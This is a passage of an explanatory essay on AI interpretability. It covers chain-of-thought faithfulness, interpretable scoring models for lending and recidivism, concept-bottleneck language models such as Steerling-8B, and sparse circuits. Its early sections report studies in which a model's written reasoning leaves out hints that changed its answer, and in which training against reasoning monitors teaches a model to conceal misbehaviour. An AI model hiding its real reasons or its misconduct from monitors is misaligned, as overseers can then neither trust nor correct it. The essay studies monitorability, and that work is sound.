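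Suppose a lender asks a language model to judge an applicant with an income of 35,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and one missed payment. The model approves the applicant, as the lender's rule requires. The lender then adds a remark to the file that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model now consistently refuses, and its reasoning cites the missed payment. Someone who read only that reasoning would not learn that the remark changed the decision.

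To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a suggested answer. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice and check how often the reasoning mentions using it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 showed that hints can change answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less faithful, because the model can learn to conceal its misbehaviour.

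The design is convincing because the experimenters know what caused the change. But real influences are more varied than planted hints, so success with hints may not carry over. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a method gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

A model's written reasoning sometimes comes too late to affect its answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes models that keep writing out reasoning after a probe can already read the final answer from their activations. Stopping the reasoning at that point cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. How often this late reasoning occurred depended on how hard the task was.

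*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that written reasoning can be unreliable even when the model can't reach the answer without it, based on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. This could happen in the loan example. A model might have to write out the division to get the debt ratio right, but the calculation wouldn't show that the manager's remark had changed the decision.

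Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, that reading a model's reasoning catches a good deal of misbehaviour. It may not continue to do so. In its own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found less incriminating information in the reasoning of its Astra model than in that of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

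The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as another learned representation, which keeps what the model needs to produce its output but may drop what a reader needs. Training models to retain more information about the output in their reasoning made that reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression.

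### Hints and activations

If the written reasoning omits a hint, the activations might still reveal its influence. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the right answer to each of the first 30 and beside a wrong answer to the last. Whenever the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again, to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell whether it had, using the NLA description at that square. The judge's results improved during the first 100 steps of NLA training, but not with the remaining 400 steps or any of the changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

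Other ways of reading a model may work better on other tasks. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares models that write out their reasoning with models that reason only in their activations. Whether a monitor could detect that a model relied on a hint depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

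Anyone who can rerun the model can test whether a hint mattered by deleting it, but it is often harder to think of the right thing to delete. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. It still replied in Russian to one such message after researchers changed "vodka", the most obvious possible cause, to "champagne", and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and eventually found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

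## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

A model that fits on an index card lists everything that can affect its decision, so nobody has to guess which details to test. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the usual objection that such a model must predict less well, and urges lenders, courts and hospitals to use understandable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

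One premise of the argument is that a post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, so an explanation that is still needed alongside the original must be wrong somewhere, and loan applicants can't tell whether it is wrong about them. The other premise is that when the data are a table of meaningful inputs, such as income and age, a simple model usually predicts about as well as a complicated one. If both premises are true, a lender that uses a black box accepts unreliable explanations and gains little or no accuracy.

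### Partial explanations and false ones

An explanation can leave things out without being false, like the earlier rule that covered only incomes below 30,000, so it doesn't follow that an imperfect explanation is wrong. Rudin gives a similar example in an appendix. A lender's model might refuse anyone who meets any one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that condition to understand the refusal.

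The argument does work against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. Rao's complexity gap theorem formalises it by showing that an explanation simpler than the simplest program for the model must give a different output somewhere. If an imitation agrees with the model on 90% of 10,000 applicants, it misreports the model's decision for 1,000 of them. Even perfect agreement would not make the imitation faithful to how the model decides. The news organisation ProPublica used a linear model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, only inputs that correlate with it.

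The more important difference is how easily an explanation can be checked. Anyone can confirm the line about delinquencies by reading the model, but there may be no fast way to prove that a network always refuses applicants with low incomes. So Rudin's premise is better put as the claim that a lender can seldom show that its post-hoc explanations are true.

Partial explanations may still be good enough for a regulator. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) studies a lending case in which the regulator wants to limit disparities between groups. It finds that both the regulator and the lender would prefer a complex model, constrained by a simple explanation based on five variables, to any fully simple model. But that result concerns oversight of the model as a whole, not the reason given to a particular person.

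### How readable models compute a prediction

A rule list is a series of conditions that one checks in order. Rudin gives this one, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
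3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The steps that produce the prediction are also the explanation, so there is no second model that could explain the first one incorrectly. The steps are also easy to dispute. For example, the list predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 21-year-old man with the same record.

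CORELS chooses the list f that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i] + \lambda\,\text{size}(f)$$

where the first term is the share of the n training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. This is close to the two-part code, which also charges for both the rule and its errors. Such searches are hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, using theorems that rule out most candidates without testing them.

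A scoring system adds up points. The earlier loan network is equivalent to one that gives two points for a sufficient income, one for a low debt ratio and one for a clean payment record, and approves the loan at three or more. An algorithm called RiskSLIM learned the system below, which estimates the risk of an arrest within three years of release from prison. The last column shows the points for a 22-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance.

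| Item | Points | This person |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 | +1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | +1 | 0 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 |

A total of s corresponds to a risk of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-1)}}$$

which is 88.1% for this person. Someone with the same record would score 2 at the age of 30, for a risk of 73.1%, and 1 at the age of 45, for a risk of 50%. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, whoever the person is.

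Generalised additive models replace the points with curves:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[Y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here g is a fixed conversion, such as from a probability to log-odds, and each f is a curve that the model learns for one input. The curve for age can fall and then level off, which a linear model can't express. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves by fitting small decision trees to one input at a time, over thousands of rounds. A neural additive model trains a separate small network for each input. A graph of each network's output against its input shows everything the network does, so nobody has to understand its inner workings. Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, and a heat map can show each of these terms.

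### COMPAS and pneumonia

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. According to Rudin, the rule list above, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, has rates of true and false positives and negatives similar to those of COMPAS on the Florida data. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

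We can learn less about machine learning from this comparison than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. The rule list therefore shows that courts can do without a secret questionnaire, but not that short lists are as accurate as the best complicated models. To support that second claim, Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which interpretable and standard methods were about equally accurate.

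Newer evidence comes from Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk assessment called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) collected the outcomes of 17,542 releases and trained scoring systems with whole-number points. These were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi, and they were designed so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. But RisCanvi is also a fairly simple model, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) with 43 inputs, and it was trained on only a seventeenth as much data, so much of the improvement may have come from better data.

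The pneumonia case is a stronger argument for readable models, although it is not mainly about accuracy. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and its term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. As described earlier, this pattern is misleading, because asthma patients probably died less often as a result of more aggressive treatment. The same pattern would appear in any test data from the same hospitals, so a model that learned it would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. A doctor can see and correct the asthma term in an additive model, but with a black box someone would have to suspect asthma first.

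*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes Watson and colleagues' opposing argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The principle is reasonable, but accuracy on past records does not guarantee better outcomes, as the asthma pattern shows.

### Insurance and credit

In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) compared how well seven models predict the number of claims per policy, using data on 163,212 Belgian car insurance policies. Their own neural additive model used seven terms that each take a single input and five that each take a pair of inputs. The table shows six of the models' results on policies held back for testing. Lower is better in every column.

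| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 0.3788 | 0.3679 | 0.2157 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.3795 | 0.3681 | 0.2172 |
| Boosted trees | 0.3798 | 0.3706 | 0.2244 |
| EBM | 0.3801 | 0.3691 | 0.2250 |
| Linear model | 0.3803 | 0.3686 | 0.2177 |
| Additive model with standard curves | 0.3840 | 0.3729 | 0.2388 |

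The neural additive model came first on all three measures, but on the first measure even the linear model was only 0.4% worse. Using a readable model didn't reduce accuracy here, largely because no method could predict claims much better than the others. The standard additive model came last, so an additive structure doesn't guarantee a good fit.

Results in credit scoring can be just as close. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained models on loans from the Lending Club platform up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The EBM scored 0.674, XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, 0.669, and logistic regression 0.665. They didn't tune the models extensively, so XGBoost could perhaps have done better. Using more than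 the ten most important inputs didn't substantially improve the results. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and that a team with an additive model won a prize.

Other comparisons favour complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, where ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found that XGBoost averaged 82.7% accuracy across 24 datasets and logistic regression averaged 79.2%. *TabTune* (2025) reports that large pretrained networks for tabular data typically beat boosted trees by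 a further 2 to 4 percentage points.

Some of this gap arises because logistic regression is a weak representative of simple models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that linear models are too simple for most such problems, and that additive models and well-optimised trees are the fair comparison. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) partly supports this. It reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but that boosted trees generally do better than neural networks. Rudin also maintains that neural networks have made no progress on problems with noisy outcomes, because they can't. The *TabTune* results are evidence against this, unless the gains come mostly from tables with little noise.

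The 2018 paper claims only that the trade-off is not necessary, and the evidence supports that, but a simple model may still be less accurate on a new dataset. A gap of three percentage points in accuracy means 3,000 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions, so a lender should train both kinds of model and compare them. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

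### The Rashomon set

There is a theoretical reason to expect good simple models for noisy data. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

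$$R(F,\theta) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the best model in the class and θ is the tolerance. If the set is large, the argument goes, it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay, using the three yes-or-no answers about income, debt ratio and missed payments. The eight combinations of answers are equally common, and the lender's rule predicts correctly for 60% of the people in each. Reversing the prediction for one combination raises the error by 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the Rashomon set contains 37 of the 256 possible rules: the lender's rule and every rule that differs from it on one or two combinations. If the lender's rule were right about everyone, each reversal would raise the error by 12.5 points,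 and the set would contain only that rule. One of the 37 rules, "approve if income is at least 30,000", is simpler than the lender's rule and is wrong 42.5% of the time instead of 40%.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describe how noise also acts indirectly, by leading analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models do worse on new data. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class then fits about equally well.

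But a large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. Suppose people were more likely to repay when an odd number of the three answers were yes. With the same noise, the set would again contain 37 rules, but any rule that ignored one of the answers would differ from the best rule on four combinations and be 10 points less accurate. Semenova and colleagues' proof that a simpler accurate model exists therefore relies on certain assumptions, mainly that simple models can closely approximate complicated ones. As an easy check, they suggest comparing several standard methods. If these perform about equally well, as they did on the Belgian policies, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile.

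### Conflicting explanations for one person

Having so many models to choose from is also a problem for anyone who wants the reason for a decision. Another of the 37 rules is "approve if at least two of the three answers are yes", which is also wrong 42.5% of the time. Both it and the income rule refuse the applicant with an income of 28,000, a low debt ratio and one missed payment. Under the income rule the missed payment made no difference, but under the two-answer rule the applicant would have been approved without it. The two explanations differ even though each is short and describes its own model exactly.

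Thackshanaramana looked for such conflicts by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, then comparing SHAP scores between pairs of models for people on whom all five agreed. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models ranked the inputs very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost and the logistic regression rated as high-risk, the top factor was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in the logistic regression.

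As a control, Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost repeatedly with different random seeds and found perfect agreement. This is weak evidence because XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the test probably compared identical models. The main finding doesn't depend on this control, although SHAP may cause some of the disagreement.

Equally accurate models can also reach different decisions. The income rule refuses someone with a low income, a low debt ratio and no missed payments, while the two-answer rule approves them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for such cases. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) suggests combining several models to make explanations more consistent, but the combination is harder to read than any one of them. In the Catalan data,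 Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models agreed about individual prisoners much more often than they would in the worst case. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigns.

Rudin regards the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That is fair, but if the lender adopts the income rule, it can truthfully tell the applicant that income decided the refusal, but not that no other rule fit the data as well.

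### The limits of readable models

Simple models stop being readable as they grow. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that predicts loan default by multiplying together powers of 42 inputs. Every part of it is visible, but hardly anyone could use it. They cut it to a rule that uses seven inputs, and across four financial datasets they found that dropping the weaker inputs reduced accuracy very little. Further simplification could change which people a model flagged even when its overall performance stayed about the same. In one example, high credit use is worth five points, short employment three and low age one, and the model flags applicants with at least six points. A simpler version flags anyone who meets two of the three conditions. A young applicant with a short employment record gets only four points, so the simpler version flags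 them and the original doesn't. The lender therefore has to make its decisions with the same version it shows to applicants.

Terms for pairs of inputs can be confusing even in a small model. In the Lending Club data, one such term suggested that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans, although the separate curves for salary and loan size looked sensible. Schwartz and colleagues found that adding nine pairs improved performance by at most 0.4%, so in this case a lender could leave them all out.

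An explanation read directly off a model can also include unnecessary conditions. Suppose a decision tree for the loan rule tests missed payments first, then the debt ratio, then income. The refused applicant's path through the tree includes all three, although the low income was enough for a refusal. *No silver bullet* shows that such paths can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. Computing a minimal sufficient reason removes them, and this is fast for trees and rule lists.

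A readable model also needs meaningful inputs. In all three of the main Lending Club models, the two most important inputs were the loan amount and the applicant's FICO score. A refusal that cites a low FICO score is faithful to the model, but the reason for the low score is in another company's formula.

A transparent model also doesn't show what causes what. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) explains in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that even a fully readable model shows only how it uses correlations. The paper adds that changing one input while holding the rest fixed may describe a situation that couldn't happen. For example, an applicant who gets a raise also lowers their debt ratio, because the ratio measures debt as a share of income. Predicting the effect of the raise requires a model of how the inputs influence each other, which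 the scoring model doesn't contain.

The evidence for simple models comes almost entirely from tabular data. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, favour interpretable models but concede that simple scores may be too inaccurate for complex medical data. A short list of pixels would explain nothing about a scan, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Labels for images and language are also much less noisy, because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, so the Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect an equally accurate simple model. Rudin acknowledges that very large neural networks dominate both fields.

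## Can a large network be built so that its explanation is part of its computation?

For scans and free text, where short models do badly, a developer can keep a large network but route its predictions through a layer that people can read. A concept bottleneck does this. One part of the model, φ, turns the input x into values c for concepts that people have named, and a second part, ψ, computes the output y from those values alone:

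$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. φ can be a network of any size, but ψ is usually linear, so the output is a weighted sum of the concept values. Training requires examples labelled with the right concepts c\* as well as the right output, and minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\ell_{\text{output}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi(x),\,c^{*}\big)$$

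Suppose a lender reads bank statements instead of application forms. A network gives each statement a value between 0 and 1 for "steady income" and another for "manageable debts". The lender doubles the first, adds the second, and approves the loan if the total is at least 2.5.

| Applicant | Steady income | Manageable debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.80 | Approve |
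| Second | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.30 | Refuse |

Anyone can see that the value for steady income made the difference. A loan officer who knows that the second applicant has had the same salary for years can also change that value from 0.70 to 1, which raises the score to 2.90 and reverses the decision.

### Leakage

Now suppose the two applicants have the same salary, but the second applicant's statement shows payments to a betting company. Gamblers in the training data defaulted more often, and the model has no concept for gambling. Training can therefore improve the predictions by lowering the steady-income value for gamblers. This adds a little to the concept loss, but a value of 0.70 still counts as a "yes", so the concept looks accurate. The refusal letter would cite unsteady income when the real reason was the betting.

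This is called leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Deleting the betting payments from the statement and rerunning the network would reveal the problem. Checking the arithmetic can't, because changing the value from 0.70 to 1 has exactly the effect that the weighted sum predicts.

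Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak. Koh and colleagues' more thorough remedy was to train φ on the concept labels alone and give ψ the correct concepts during its own training, so that errors in the final output never influence the concept values. But this loses the information about gambling, so the lender predicts defaults less well. Leakage can mean that the list of concepts is too short. Ismail and colleagues therefore added a second set of concepts, without names, which carry whatever the named ones leave out.

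### The concept module in Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has applied this idea to a language model with eight billion parameters, called Steerling-8B, which it described in detail in August 2026. Most of the model is a transformer, the standard network design for language. At each position in a text, the transformer produces a list h of 4,096 activations, and a linear final layer turns them into a score for every word or word fragment that could go there. Steerling has a concept module between the two, which splits h into three parts:

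$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here kᵢ is the value of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the direction that the model has learned for it. There are 33,732 named concepts. The u and U are the same for about 100,000 further concepts, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the release announcement, calls "discovered" because the model learns them without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each candidate word y splits in the same way:

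$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where W_y is the final layer's list of weights for y. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position, so a person could read the whole list.

The loss has four terms. The first is the usual error in predicting text. The second compares the named concepts with labels. Each label covers a whole passage, so the model combines a concept's values kₜ at each position into the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ). For example, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.64. The third term trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the correct named concepts leave out, and the fourth penalises correlation between the two groups. Training also drops some of the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.

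To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the predicted named concepts with the correct ones during training. It did this every time at first, then half the time, and not at all by the end of the second training stage. Phasing out the replacements makes sense because the finished model has to work from its own predictions, but it also removes a safeguard against leakage.

### Five conditions

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure ensures five things about a given type of explanation.

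| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities that the explanation cites help to compute the output | The final layer receives the sum of the concepts and the residual |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance | If the residual stays fixed, changing a concept's value changes the score by exactly the predicted amount |
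| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | The model trains on texts with hidden words |
| Interpretation | The description of each quantity is accurate | Labels tie the named concepts to their descriptions |
| Coverage | The cited quantities account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Training pushes the residual towards zero, and the explanation includes it |

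The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. Leakage violates only the interpretation condition. Guide Labs also states that meeting all five wouldn't make the whole network understandable, since they apply only to the explanations the model is built to give.

Steerling produces text in an unusual way because of the validity condition. Most language models write one word after another. Steerling is a masked diffusion model. Training replaces a random share of the text with a mask symbol, and the model learns to fill in the gaps. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in the position it is most confident about, then the next, until the block is complete. Because it was trained on many texts with words missing, a loan file with the words "missed payment" hidden is not an unusual kind of input.

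Steerling scores words with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. This fits the condition less well than Guide Labs suggests. The method averages over blends of the mask and the word, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, but the model was trained only on whole words and whole masks. Masking the word and rerunning the model would avoid the problem.

The model also needed specific training to respond reliably to edits to its concepts. After the first training stage, Guide Labs tried to make the model write about a chosen concept by adding that concept's direction to the transformer's later layers. This often failed for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then added short training phases that included such edits. Over the second training stage, an automated judge's average score for the presence of the chosen concept rose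 from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

### Where the concept names come from

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model learned to apply the resulting labels and labeled the full training text of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

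A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs had people check the concepts and their names. Nine annotators looked at the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts, without seeing its name. They reported a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and noise in 17%, and the rest were borderline. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The library's own names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names belonging to similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08.

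The study is good evidence that the names suit the passages, but it didn't test whether Steerling's concept values correspond to the names. Two other measurements are relevant to that question. In one, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that its direction promotes. The average was 3.81 out of 5 for the final model. This rating tests a concept's effect on the output, but not what makes the concept active.

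The other measurement is the concept loss on new text, which was 0.002. The labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. The reported figure therefore doesn't show whether Steerling detects concepts well.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding the absolute sizes of the named, unnamed and residual parts of a score and calculating the share that comes from the first two. The residual's share averaged 15% after the first training stage, 12% after the second and 11% in the final model. Guide Labs kept the residual because removing it entirely made performance much worse in smaller trial models.

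An average of 11% can still decide an outcome. Suppose the model has to choose between two words in a letter to an applicant.

| Word | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 3.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| "approve" | 3.4 | 5.4 | −0.4 | 8.4 |

The residual makes up 11% of the first score and 4% of the second. But the concepts together favour "approve" by 8.8 to 8.2, so the residual caused the refusal. The measure also counts unnamed concepts as covered, and in this example they contribute more than the named ones. A lender would need to know how much of the difference between the two words comes from concepts it can name to an applicant.

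The split is exact only because Guide Labs defines the residual as h minus the concepts, so the parts would add up to h even if the concept directions were random. The final layer therefore receives the same h that the transformer produced, and the scores would be the same if the concept module were taken out of the finished model and the transformer connected directly to the final layer. Changing a concept's value affects the output only if the residual isn't recalculated to compensate. Steerling differs from an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder attached because, during training, its final layer often had to work with the correct concepts or with part of the residual missing. One could test how much the concepts contribute to the answers by removing the residual from the finished model and counting how many answers change.

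Concept directions make up most of the input to *Steerling-8B*'s final layer. An early LessWrong post on the model therefore overstated the problem when it objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions. But the post was right that matching the labels isn't enough, as leakage shows.

A more basic limit is that the concept module comes at the end of the network. About 96% of the parameters lie outside it, and they compute the activations it uses to identify concepts. If "credit risk" contributed most to a loan refusal, the explanation doesn't show whether the model inferred that risk from a missed payment or from the applicant's surname.

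Another difficulty is that the labels describe the passage the model is filling in. In a letter refusing a loan, a concept such as "loan denial" should be active whatever the grounds for refusal. Citing that concept would correctly explain the choice of words, but it would only repeat the decision to the applicant.

Masking can fill part of this gap. The lender could hide the missed payment, rerun the model and see whether "credit risk" falls, then do the same with the surname. This would connect particular facts to a concept and the concept to the output, which isn't possible with most language models. It still wouldn't explain how the network gets from the facts to the concept.

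### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs trained ordinary word-by-word language models and masked diffusion language models, each with and without the concept module, at several sizes and with four amounts of computing. In curves fitted to the results, prediction error fell at least as fast with more computing when the module was present. For the word-by-word models, it fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.070 with the module and C^−0.060 without it, where C is the amount of computing. Guide Labs attributes this apparent advantage to the module making the smallest models worse, because it takes up about 89% of their parameters. It takes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and would take up less than 1% in the largest current models if the list of concepts stayed the same length.

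The conclusion that interpretability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale goes further than the experiments. The runs listed in the appendix of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. The models without the module span a factor of only 17. Steerling used about 250 times more computing than the largest of these runs. Its prediction error was 2.72, close to the 2.61 extrapolated from the curves, so the trend seems to hold for models with the module. Guide Labs compares Steerling with other groups' models, not with an identical model that lacks the module, so it is uncertain how much the module reduces performance at that size.

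On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more computing, averaged about 57.8%. The claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers is based on this comparison. Steerling did better than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap widened after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. It then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five comparable models. Since the models also differ in their training data, neither comparison shows how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

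Some of the loss came from the masking. In the first training stage, Guide Labs gradually hid more of each text. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the stage, when about half of the text was hidden, and then fell by about a quarter. Switching back to a uniform mix of light and heavy masking, together with better data, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

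Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it sells models of this kind. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on Steerling and called it "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". Plant and Guo also co-wrote the technical paper, which reports training failures more openly than most, but its claims about cost and interpretability would be stronger if an outside group had tested them.

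### Networks with mostly missing connections

A concept module is easy to add because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the rest readable as well. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers forced nearly all of these connections to be zero, hoping that a neuron with only a few connections would have a simple function.

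The procedure is a small change to normal training. After each update, it keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The models were trained on Python code.

To see whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of nodes and the connections between them) that could still do the task. They deleted every other node by freezing its activation at its average value. At the same task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

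They traced one circuit in full. Python lets programmers start a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, but it has to end with the same kind. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in four steps:

1. The opening mark sets activations that differ between single and double marks.
2. One neuron becomes positive for either kind of mark, and so detects that there is a quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
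3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit works without the rest of the model, and that the model fails at the task without the circuit's few connections. This is a complete explanation of a decision, with no residual and no opaque network feeding into it. The nodes' meanings may not hold everywhere, though. Some nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, and the circuit uses only 9 of the main components' 41 connections.

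Another circuit helped Gao and colleagues predict mistakes. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, the same as one in 20. They therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is strong evidence that the explanation is faithful.

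### The price of sparse weights

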